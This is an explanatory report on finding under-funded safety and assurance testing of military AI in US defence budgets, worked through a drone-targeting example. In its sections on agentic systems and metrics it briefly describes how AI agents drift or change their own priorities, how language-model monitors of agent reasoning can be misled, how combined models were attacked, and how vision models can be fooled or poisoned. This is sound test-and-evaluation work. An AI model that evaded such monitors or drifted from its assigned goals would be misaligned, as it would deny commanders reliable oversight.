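# Research gaps in military AI: finding under-funded safety and assurance work in defence budgets

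## What AI assurance is and how a defence budget pays for it

AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system will perform as intended, within acceptable risk, in its intended use. Armed forces buy AI to sort intelligence, manage logistics and steer unmanned vehicles, and without such evidence a commander can only guess whether a system is reliable. Producing the evidence costs money, because somebody has to collect test data, keep ranges open, run trials and pay people who can interpret the results. A research gap here is assurance work that nobody does, or that people do too little of, and the practical question is whether more money would get it done. An outsider can get furthest with that question in the United States, because the Department of Defense (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) publishes its budget in unusual detail.

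An AI that proposes targets from drone video might scan the footage, mark the objects it classifies as missile launchers, and pass them to an officer, who decides what to do. Like most recent AI, it would rely on machine learning, in which developers give a model many examples with correct answers and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves older, rule-based AI to ordinary software testing. Machine learning is harder to test because a small change in the image can change the answer, a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain meaning, and its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. Testers cannot try every possible input, and they cannot safely assume that a good result in one place will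 hold in another.

### Claims, evidence and tests

Evidence has to support a claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same top-level claim for every military AI system: when used within its defined scope, it will do its job and bring no unacceptable risk throughout its life. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Every system carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

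An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to the evidence for it. For the drone software, the top claim breaks down into smaller ones: the model finds launchers in the terrain where the army will fly, officers notice when it is wrong, an enemy cannot fool it with paint or netting, and it performs as well after the next update. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test report or the results of a team that tried to deceive the model, and any claim without evidence is a gap.

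Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), also want developers to write an assurance plan early on, setting out the activities, responsibilities, schedule and resources that the assurance case will require. Estimates of what assurance ought to cost would start from such a plan. But the framework is a proposal that sets no pass marks for any system, and they say that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

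Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it works in the conditions where people will use it. Suppose the test footage shows 200 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, and the model marks 180 objects as launchers, 150 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 150 out of 180, or 83%. If the specification requires at least 70% recall and 80% precision, the software passes verification.

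If the same software is flown over a district with 20 launchers among the same 10,000 other vehicles, and its error rates don't change, it finds 15 launchers and wrongly marks 30 other vehicles. Its precision drops to 15 out of 45, so two in three proposed targets are buses, tractors or something else. The test footage had too many launchers in it, so it lacked what the Department of Defense guidebook calls representativeness, which means that test data should have the same mix of objects and conditions, and the same relations between them, as the intended mission.

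Test and evaluation means trying a system under set conditions and judging the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the audit office of Congress, sets out the main types. Contractors and government testers carry out developmental testing to give designers feedback before initial production or deployment. For the drone software, that would mean tests on recorded footage first and test flights later. In operational testing, the government checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. For the drone software, those conditions would include tired officers, a video link that drops out, and an opposing force that hides its launchers. Live-fire testing measures how well weapons kill and how well platforms survive, and matters more for an armed drone than for its video software. Defence policy encourages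 testers to combine developmental and operational testing and share the data.

Several US offices share the responsibility for all this.

- The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing and must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. The office set procedures for AI in the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), some months before the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff.
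- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering makes policy for developmental testing. The guidebook comes from this office.
- The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) plans and invests in the ranges, laboratories and other facilities where tests take place.
- CDAO promotes the use of AI across the department and develops common methods for testing it.
- The test organisations of the Army, Navy and Air Force plan and run the tests. The Air Force Test Center, to take the one that the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes, has tested aircraft and their systems since 1951; a separate Air Force centre does operational testing.

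The programme office that buys the drone software usually also has its own test money, so the money for one system's assurance can be spread across several parts of the budget.

### Three kinds of gap

If the drone software's assurance case has no evidence for its claim about unfamiliar terrain, anyone who wants to ask for money needs to know why first.

It may be a knowledge gap, meaning nobody yet knows how to measure or test the property in question. Say the army wants to know how often the model will fail on scenes unlike anything in its training or test footage. Kapusta and colleagues point out that typically no formal theory guarantees how such models behave. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's research and engineering office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". More test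 flights would add footage of particular places but would not answer the general question. That takes research, and nobody can promise when it will produce an answer or what it will cost.

In a capacity gap, testers know the method but have too few facilities, data or staff to apply it. For example, they know how to measure recall over snow. They fly over it, label the vehicles in the footage by hand, and count how many the system detected. But they can't run the test if the only suitable range has no free weeks in winter, or if nobody in the unit is trained to label infrared video. Money for range time, footage and trained staff helps, but slowly, because ranges take years to build and testers take time to train. AI probably widens this gap for a while. According to slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cybersecurity, AI will change the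 cost and schedule of tests and what testers must know and do.

A funding gap is the difference between the estimated cost of needed assurance work and the money budgeted for it. For example, a programme may need ten test flights but have money for only six, even though the range has free weeks, the crew is ready and everyone agrees on the method. A transfer of money would close this gap, possibly within the year.

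Misdiagnosing a gap wastes money. Ten more test flights will not produce a theory of unfamiliar scenes, and a research grant on snow would pay someone to discover what testers already know. The kinds of gap overlap in practice, since many shortages of test staff probably began as funding gaps several budgets earlier, but asking what would happen if the money arrived tomorrow still helps to tell them apart.

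### What counts as under-funded

Calling assurance work under-funded requires a stated need, a cost estimate, and a budget line that falls short of the estimate. In the drone case, the programme's test strategy might require winter trials, its engineers might estimate their cost at $10 million, and the budget might provide $6 million, leaving the work under-funded by $4 million. Without the test strategy, the trials would be only someone's preference, and without the estimate, nobody could tell whether $6 million was enough.

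A small budget line for important work does not by itself prove neglect, though people often treat it as proof. Another office may pay for the test flights, the contractor may have included them in the price of the software, or the work may just be cheap. A line with a total that looks adequate can also leave a necessary test unfunded, because the total covers many other things. The cost of closing a knowledge gap is hard to estimate, so a claim that such work is under-funded should give a range and explain how it was estimated.

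### How a need becomes money

The Pentagon divides money among competing needs through a yearly process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the stages. In planning, the Under Secretary for Policy leads the work of turning national strategy into guidance on what to buy and what to give up. In programming, each military department and agency writes a five-year spending plan, which the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews. In budgeting, the departments and agencies turn the first year of their plans into detailed budgets, which the Comptroller's staff review. The result typically goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress as part of the President's request in February, although the research request for fiscal 2027 is dated April 2026.

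The budget cycle typically starts more than two years before the year the department expects to spend the money in. A tester who discovers this autumn that the drone model confuses launchers with grain trucks may wait until late 2028 for new money by the ordinary route. By then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Until the new money arrives, the programme has to take funds from something else.

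Each five-year plan drawn up at the programming stage describes the risks of programmes that are "unfunded, underfunded, or overfunded", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials therefore record the kind of judgement that an outsider looking for funding gaps wants, but they do so in internal documents. The outsider sees only the resulting budget request and has to infer those judgements from it.

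The process is also in flux. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress proposed replacing it altogether. The department promises to modernise it on the page *Department of War's Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, which still uses the old name. The Pentagon has abolished JCIDS, the system that validated military requirements and where many needs were first officially named, and created a Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, as Defense Daily reported in *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. Older budget guides still describe JCIDS as if it existed.

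After receiving the request, Congress passes two kinds of law. The authorization act sets defence policy and approves programmes at stated amounts, but only the appropriations act supplies the money. Congress also uses the authorization act and its accompanying committee reports to order studies. The GAO review of weapons testing, for example, began with a provision in one of these House reports. Once the money is appropriated, the department commits it by signing a contract (an obligation) and later pays the bills (an expenditure).

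A single budget line can therefore have different requested, authorized, appropriated and spent amounts. A funding gap calculated from the request may have closed by the time Congress has voted.

### Reading the budget documents

Most money for defence research, and much of the money for testing, comes from the appropriation title called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). The title has separate accounts for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, one for defence-wide agencies, and a small one for operational test and evaluation. This last account holds only part of the money for operational tests, because programmes budget for their own.

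Budget officials also sort RDT&E into eight budget activities by type of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists each activity's code and name.

| Code | Budget activity | Example for the drone-video software |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | A theory of how vision models fail on unfamiliar scenes |
| 6.2 | Applied research | A laboratory method that flags unfamiliar scenes in aerial video |
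| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | A demonstration of that method on a flying drone |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | A prototype of the targeting software, with early tests |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | The full system, with its tests before production |
| 6.6 | RDT&E management support | A test range and the staff who run it |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | An upgrade for drones already in service, with its tests |
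| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Continuous development of the software, as a pilot |

The kinds of gap correspond roughly to the budget codes. Money to close a knowledge gap mostly belongs in 6.1 to 6.3, and money for test ranges mostly belongs in 6.6. A programme's own tests appear under 6.4, 6.5 or 6.7.

Each budget activity is divided into program elements, numbered lines that each cover one activity. The R-1 exhibit lists every RDT&E program element and its amounts, one per row, but explains little about them. The R-2 describes and justifies what a single element pays for, and the R-2a does the same for each project within it. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2022) also requires an R-3, a cost breakdown with entries for developmental, operational and live-fire testing. The R-3 is the most useful of these exhibits for finding assurance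 funding.

The regulation requires an R-3 only for budget activities 4, 5 and 7. If the army develops its drone software as a software pilot under activity 8, it does not have to give Congress this breakdown, and the general description of the project may not show test money separately. Even a complete R-3 has no required entry for labelled data or for attempts to deceive a model.

A budget line can mislead when read alone. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists three Army program elements with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, one each for basic research, applied research and advanced technology. All three have money for 2026 but are blank for 2027. The Army may have ended the work or moved it into other elements, as services often do. The R-1 alone doesn't show which, but the Department of Defense regulation requires officials to note in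 the R-2 when an element ends or its money moves elsewhere. Classified programmes are even harder to interpret because the R-1 combines them into single rows that show only a total.

Some assurance money never appears in the R-1. Under the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2008), RDT&E pays for developmental testing and for initial operational testing before the department accepts a system. Operation and maintenance money, which covers running costs, pays for testing that sustains systems in service and for minor software releases, meaning those that bring no significant gain in performance and need no extensive testing.

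That rule predates most military machine learning and fits it awkwardly. If the army retrains the drone model on last month's footage, the work looks like maintenance. But the retrained model may make mistakes that the old one did not, so it may need a good deal of testing, which makes the work look like development. An official could argue for either account, though the regulation's default in doubtful cases is RDT&E. Kapusta and colleagues count monitoring and reassessment after fielding as a full phase of assurance, so a reader who looks only at RDT&E will miss any part of that phase the army pays for with maintenance money.

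Defence funding is also either discretionary or mandatory. Congress votes discretionary money every year in appropriations acts. Mandatory money comes from other laws, which in recent US defence budgets have been reconciliation laws, budget laws that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The 2025 reconciliation law gave defence a large sum that stays available until the end of September 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested nearly $1.5 trillion, including about $350 billion through another reconciliation package that was still only a plan when Aerospace America reported on the request in April 2026.

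The R-1 lists discretionary and mandatory funding in separate columns. If officials move a test project from the discretionary column to the mandatory one, the discretionary amount falls, and someone who reads only that column will wrongly conclude that funding was cut. The move is still risky, because the project then depends on a second law that Congress may never pass.

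## Working out what evidence a military AI system needs

The search for research gaps has to start from the systems, because a budget lists only work that somebody has decided to pay for and leaves out work that everybody forgot. Anyone who knows what a system is for can work out what evidence its assurance case needs, and then ask whether anybody can produce it.

### From claims to resources

The procedure has five steps.

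1. List the AI systems that the armed forces intend to field, with the intended use of each.
2. State the claims that must hold before anyone relies on each system in that use.
3. Name the evidence that would support each claim.
4. Name the method that yields the evidence.
5. Name the facility, data and staff that the method requires.

Each broken link in the chain is only a candidate gap, because another office may be doing the work unseen. A link may be broken because no method exists, or because the method needs a test range that is fully booked.

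Listing the systems is hard because much military AI has no project of its own. A US list might begin with the seven "pace-setting projects" that the Secretary of War named in January 2026. They include Agent Network, which develops AI for battle management, and GenAI.mil, which gives personnel access to AI at every level of classification, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. However, a search for "artificial intelligence" in programme titles would miss a targeting aid for a combat vehicle. Courtney notes that the Army typically manages such an aid inside the office that buys the vehicle, and fits the test plan to the vehicle.

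The list should include the intended use because the claims depend on it. Some mistakes that are acceptable when a model summarises maintenance logs would be intolerable when it summarises intelligence before a strike.

Claims need enough detail for a test to prove them wrong. "The software is robust" is too vague to test. A tester could check the claim "The software finds at least 70% of launchers over snow in daylight" by flying in those conditions and counting how many launchers the software finds, though somebody still has to choose suitable metrics and sample sizes.

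For the drone software that proposes targets, part of the result might look like this. The shortages are imaginary.

| Claim | Evidence | Method | Facility, data and staff | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds launchers in winter terrain | Recall and precision over snow | Test flights, then labelling by hand | Winter range, infrared footage, trained labellers | The range has no free weeks in winter (capacity gap) |
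| Officers notice when the model is wrong | Share of false proposals that officers reject | Trials with planted errors and realistic time pressure | Simulator, serving officers, specialists in human performance | The programme can pay for two of the five trials it needs (funding gap) |
| Paint or netting will not fool the model | Recall against disguised launchers | A team that tries to deceive the model | Mock launchers, people who know how to attack vision models | The test unit has no such people (capacity gap) |
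| The model performs as well after an update | Results of the old and new versions on the same footage | A repeat test after each retraining | Footage that the developer has never seen | The developer has already trained on all the footage (capacity gap) |
| The model warns officers about unfamiliar scenes | Share of unfamiliar scenes that pass without a warning | None that covers scenes nobody has thought of | Unknown | Nobody knows how to measure this in general (knowledge gap) |

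The rows depend on one another. In the earlier example of a district with 20 launchers, the software proposed 15 launchers and 30 other vehicles. If officers reject 24 of the 30 false proposals and none of the real ones, 15 of the remaining 21 proposals (71%) are launchers. If tired officers approve everything, the figure stays at 33%. An army that paid for the test flights but skipped the trials with officers would not know which of these results to expect.

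US programmes already draw up part of this table. The Department of Defense requires an Integrated Decision Support Key, which records a programme's decisions and the test data that should support them (Saunders, Borton and Werner, 2025). A companion table, the Evaluation Matrix, links measures of system performance to their test data (Acquisition Innovation Research Center). For large programmes, Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance also covers the resources needed for modelling and simulation.

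An outsider who can't get these tables can still make a rough version, which may even include something the official ones leave out. The Decision Support Key starts from a programme's decisions, so it could easily omit a claim that no scheduled decision depends on, such as how well the drone model performs after a routine update.

### Claims that are easy to miss

A claim that nobody thinks of will be missing from the table. The assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues offers some protection against this. In its first phase, developers write down the mission need, the AI components, the people and systems the AI will interact with, and the misuse they can foresee. They then define claims, decide what types of evidence would support them, and assign staff, schedules and resources. In the second phase, they test, fix and retest until the responsible officials accept the assurance case.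 The last phase covers the system's life after fielding.

Kapusta and colleagues also describe six difficulties that AI adds to ordinary assurance, and these make a useful checklist. The drone example has already run into two of them, unrepresentative data and unpredictable behaviour. The other four suggest claims that a programme could overlook:

- Operators often cannot see why a model gave an answer, which makes its errors harder to catch and its failures harder to diagnose. The army might need a claim that officers can tell what in the image led the software to mark an object.
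- Models change after deployment, through retraining or continuous learning, and their surroundings change too. Testing each update covers only part of this, because a model that nobody has touched can also get worse when the enemy buys new trucks.
- Enemies can attack a model in several ways. The row about paint and netting covers deception in the field, but an enemy might instead tamper with the training footage.
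- AI has to work with old equipment, real operators and strict time limits. Accurate proposals are useless if they reach the officer after the launcher has driven away, and the software should fail safely when the video link drops.

Some claims are missed because no office sees them as its responsibility. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look only for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without testing whether a doctored image could make it swerve. They also use different terms, since security specialists talk about threats and exploits while safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps. Tests that no office clearly owns are probably more likely than most to lack funding, because each office can assume that another will pay for them.

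The checklist is not based on a study of past failures, so a programme could work through all six difficulties and still miss something. It also hardly covers AI agents, which the Pentagon has since begun to adopt for command and control.

### When test results no longer support the claim

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use and where to look for information. When the Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing test methods could support such promises.

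Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly by US, British and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on.

Finally, they compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent can keep memories between sessions, change its own priorities, connect to new tools after deployment, devise actions that nobody listed in advance, and pick its own sources. Small variations build up over its many steps. It may also delegate work to other agents in ordinary language. Richard and colleagues concluded that these properties weaken all eight assumptions, but derived narrower claims for seven of them that an assurance case might still support.

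| Group | What testers assume | Claims to support instead |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one; they know the inputs in advance; they know which tools and systems the AI will connect to | Commanders trust the agent only in a limited role and context; evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks fine; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
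| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process; results stay valid until somebody declares a change; the goal stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach every stored item that affects decisions, in time to matter |
| Composability | A component behaves in the whole system much as it did alone | Testers re-establish confidence in the whole assembly; they can observe and test the messages between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the group |
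| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | None |

In one scenario, an agent that manages forces proposes shifting a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, pulling away the unit screening it. A tester who sorts proposals by type would see two unit reassignments, test one, and wrongly assume that the test covers the other.

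In another scenario, an agent keeps a picture of the situation at sea up to date across watch handovers. It passes on its inferences along with its observations, without marking which is which. Over time, these memories change how it behaves. The old test results gradually go out of date, but the usual rules do not require a new test because nobody has changed the software.

The same could happen to the drone software if the army turned it into an agent that stored data from earlier flights and decided which other drones to query. Its recall would then depend partly on what it had stored and which drones responded, so the 75% measured in the original trial would be a poor guide to its recall on later flights.

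A programme may have run every test in its plan and still have no good reason to claim that the system will behave the same way in the field. Each row of the table therefore also needs to include the question of whether the test result would still hold in service.

The ten narrower claims would take quite different work to support. Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and comparing the recorded steps. This mostly takes computing power and staff, so a shortage of either would be a capacity gap.

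Recognising an unsafe plan is closer to a knowledge gap. One proposal is to have a language model grade the record of the agent's steps. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such grader did well on every type of task. They also cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these graders to explore and sort results rather than to certify a system.

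Groups of agents can also be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. Richard and colleagues report an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two apparently safe models, compared with less than 3% when attacking the models individually. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it suggests that paying only for tests of individual agents would not provide evidence that the agents are safe together.

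Some evidence can be gathered only once a system is in service. Richard and colleagues want the decision to field an agent to stay under review, with expiry conditions for the evidence and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. Part of the cost would then come after the agent is fielded.

The paper derives no claims about human supervision, although it calls this the largest gap. Evidence about supervision would require experiments with people, which lie outside the practices reviewed, and a stable measure of the agent's performance against which to judge operators' trust in it. Until someone does that work, a promise of human oversight has little support beyond the presence of an operator.

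Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent themselves. Most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agents, and many of the remedies they discuss appear only in preprints. Classified programmes, or testers who never wrote down their methods, may already have solutions. The paper's table is still a good list of candidate gaps, because a programme that has solved one of these problems should be able to show how.

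### Whether policy requires the evidence

A claim can go untested even when a method, a test range and trained staff are available, because no rule requires the test. For each piece of evidence, the table should therefore also name the rule that requires it, the person who must produce it, and the deadline. Where no such rule exists, a programme manager who runs short of money is free to drop the test.

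In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) checked the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying custom software, in this way. They compared two hypothetical programmes, one for a targeting AI that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator, and one for a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes by fixed rules. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and asked whether policy gave staff usable instructions on five concerns. They rated coverage "explicit" if policy set a direct requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing meaningful.

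For the targeting AI, only testing earned an explicit rating. The other four concerns came out as partial, and none as absent.

- On data, policy covers protection and legal rights. It does not make programmes record where training data came from, how good the labels are, or which version they used. Without those records, retraining may prove impossible later.
- On security, policy is strong on ordinary cyber risks, but programmes need not keep a record that links each release to its data, model and settings. After a bad recommendation, engineers might be unable to tell a software exploit from poisoned data.
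- On life after fielding, policy calls for monitoring without fixing how far performance may fall before somebody has to retrain or reapprove the model.
- On human oversight, the department has plenty of principles. The pathway has no fixed point at which anyone must verify that operators can override the system.

The same policies were generally good enough for the flight planner, which suggests that the weak spots come from the special needs of AI and not from a pathway that is vague about everything.

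Lugo and Davis gave the explicit rating because separate CDAO guidance supplies the detail on testing AI that the pathway's own instructions mostly lack. A programme office that never finds this guidance may test the targeting AI as if it were a flight planner.

Lugo and Davis assigned the ratings by judgement, and only one of them did the scoring. Their November 2025 list of principal documents omits the Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI and the department's guidebook on developmental testing, although both had already been published. Including the manual might improve the rating for life after fielding, because Courtney quotes it as requiring programme managers to detect, track and respond to deviations in performance after deployment. The effect would depend on how precisely the manual defines a deviation.

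The department has also amended the instruction behind all its acquisition pathways since then, in April 2026, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Anyone using the ratings in a budget argument should first repeat the check on the current documents.

Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, looked at how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI. He compared their methods with the Secretary's January 2026 memorandum, which orders faster adoption, and with the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which adds rules on security and governance. He found six gaps: slow approval of software for military networks, incompatible data, differing standards of evidence, unclear intellectual property rights, uneven training, and security testing that is separate from other testing. The memorandum and the act partly address several of these. For example, the memorandum orders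 the services to share data catalogues within 30 days, but a tester may still have to reformat another service's data because the labels follow different conventions.

Two of the problems that Courtney thinks neither directive solves concern evidence. One is that each service decides for itself what evidence is enough, including the statistical methods, the sample sizes and the attacks a model must withstand. If the Air Force approved an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's assurance case. The authorization act orders a common assessment framework, but he expects it in June 2027, too late for the projects already under way.

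This fits the explicit rating that Lugo and Davis gave testing. Policy can clearly require a programme to test its AI without specifying how much testing is enough. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a funding estimate, because the cost of a test campaign depends heavily on the number of trials.

The other problem is deliberate attack, since a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool. The authorization act calls for a security framework for AI, and the operational testing manual sets out how to test performance, but Courtney argues that nothing connects the two. He wants attacks on the model to be a required part of testing. In March 2026 the department issued a new manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Before counting this as a gap, an analyst should check whether the new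 manual covers attacks on models as well as on networks.

Courtney is also concerned that older commercial licences may stop one service from using another's model, and that there is no standing process for one service to accept a model that another has approved. He notes that the memorandum's monthly reports track new capabilities but not the performance of systems already in use. He acknowledges that he gives no cost estimates for any of his proposals, so the gaps he identifies are still candidates that a later ranking cannot yet compare by cost.

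All four studies rely mainly on documents, and a rule on paper does not show that testing happens. A programme office can satisfy a requirement for a test strategy with a few vague paragraphs, or get permission to skip it. The January memorandum makes such permission easier to get by creating a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. Much of the policy on AI testing is in department manuals and guidance, so the board could presumably waive a good deal of it. Documents can also understate testing, since a careful test team may do more than the rules require. Finding out how much testing a particular programme does takes test reports, audits or interviews with the testers.

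## Finding gaps in metrics and test methods

Most rows in a table of claims and evidence depend on a number, such as recall over snow. A programme can report such a number every month without anyone being able to use it. A usable metric meets four criteria:

1. Its definition is so exact that two teams with the same data would get the same figure.
2. Testers can measure it with the access, data and time they have.
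3. A better figure means a better mission outcome or less harm.
4. The figure holds when conditions change, or changes in a way that testers can predict.

### Applying the criteria

Metric definitions often leave more open than they appear to. Suppose a launcher is in view for 100 frames of video and the drone software marks it in 40 of them. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule under which the software must mark a vehicle in at least half the frames that show it, with a confidence of at least 0.35. The software missed the launcher by that rule, but found it if one marked frame is enough. A contractor and a government test unit could therefore both report recall honestly but get different figures because they used different rules.

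What testers can measure depends on what they have access to. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from machine-learning research do not suit US defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and a separate government organisation tests it. For example, a test unit that never receives the training data cannot use a method that requires it. Anyone who finds a published method should therefore check what access it needs. If the contractor has the data, a contract clause requiring the contractor to share it may close the gap more cheaply than a research grant.

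Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can fail the third criterion. In the district with 20 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, software that never marked anything would classify 99.8% of the vehicles correctly while missing every launcher.

A metric that tracks harm still needs a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He based this limit on the everyday risks that people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that there is no agreed limit for AI. They also reject average human performance as a substitute, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

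Their paper is partly a polemic against the AI industry's influence on defence, but this argument does not depend on its politics. An officer who misses 10% of launchers probably makes scattered errors, whereas a model with the same miss rate might miss every launcher under one type of netting. Comparing their miss rates still helps a commander decide whether the software is worth having, but does not show that it is safe.

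### Five properties

The table gives a possible metric for each of five properties of the drone software, with its main weakness.

| Property | Possible metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recall and precision | Precision changes with the mix of vehicles |
| Calibration | Gap between the software's stated confidence and the share of its marks that are right | The gap changes with the mix of vehicles |
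| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Loss of recall in new conditions | Nobody can list all the new conditions |
| Resistance to attack | Share of a test team's attacks that fail | Attackers keep improving |
| Human and machine together | Share of officers' final decisions that are right, and the time they take | Trials are costly, and officers' habits change |

Recall and precision are easier to work with than other metrics because testers know how to define and measure both. Recall carries over from one district to another as long as the model's error rates stay the same, but precision does not carry over even then. In the earlier example, it fell from 83% to 33%.

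Calibration matters if officers see a confidence figure beside each mark. If the figures are well calibrated, about 80% of the marks given 80% confidence will be right. Testers group the marks by confidence, find the gap between the stated confidence and the percentage that are right in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more marks. If 80 of 100 marks at 90% confidence are right, and 60 of 100 marks at 60% confidence are right, the gaps are ten points and zero, and the average is five points.

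Confidence scores that are well calibrated on test footage may not be well calibrated in a different district. Suppose the software shows 83% beside every mark. That is perfect calibration on the test footage, where 150 of 180 marks were right, but it is 50 points too high in the district where only 15 of 45 are right. The army can correct the score if it knows how much rarer launchers are in the district. The odds that a mark was right were 5 to 1 on the test footage. If launchers are ten times rarer relative to other vehicles, dividing the odds by ten gives 1 to 2, or 33%. However, the army usually doesn't know how many launchers are in the district, because it sent the drone to find out.

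Testers can measure robustness to an unfamiliar condition they can name, such as snow, by comparing the software's recall in snow with its recall elsewhere. They can't do this for conditions nobody has thought of, which are the knowledge gap in the earlier drone table. They can partly address that gap by leaving snow out of the training footage and checking whether the software warns officers when snow appears. But this tests only a surprise the testers chose, and nobody knows how well the result predicts the software's response to other surprises.

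Testers can measure resistance to attack by counting how many attempts by a red team, people who play the enemy, fool the software. The result depends on the team's skills, tools and time. NIST, the US standards institute, says security evaluations should keep changing because real adversaries look for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. It recommends competitions in which people attack real models. Software that resists 95% of attempts in a red-team test may still be fooled more than one time in 20 in the field, because an enemy who finds a pattern of netting that works can put it on every launcher.

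The performance of officers and software together is the closest of the five to the mission outcome, but it is hard to measure well. If ten officers judge 30 proposals each, the 300 results are not independent, because each officer's habits affect all 30 of their answers. Officers also expect mistakes when they know they are in a trial, but after two months of good proposals they may approve the next one without looking. The army would therefore need to repeat the measurement in service.

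### How many trials a rare failure takes

Some failures are unacceptable even if they are rare. Say the army wants to claim that the drone software will mark fewer than 1% of ambulances as launchers. In each trial, the drone flies past an ambulance, and the software fails if it marks the ambulance as a launcher.

Call the true failure rate p. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, testers need enough trials that a system with a rate of 1% would get through them all without a failure at most 5% of the time:

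0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The army therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, the same formula gives 2,995. Dividing three by the limit gives a quick approximation.

If testers want to allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473.

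| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1% in each of 12 conditions, tested separately | 0 | 3,588 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed in advance. A unit that plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one failure has about a 7.6% chance of passing a system with a failure rate of exactly 1%, instead of the 5% it claims.

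A budget that covers exactly 299 trials leaves no room for a failure, so the test will also reject many good systems. Software that fails once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. With 473 trials and one permitted failure, its chance of rejection drops to about 8%.

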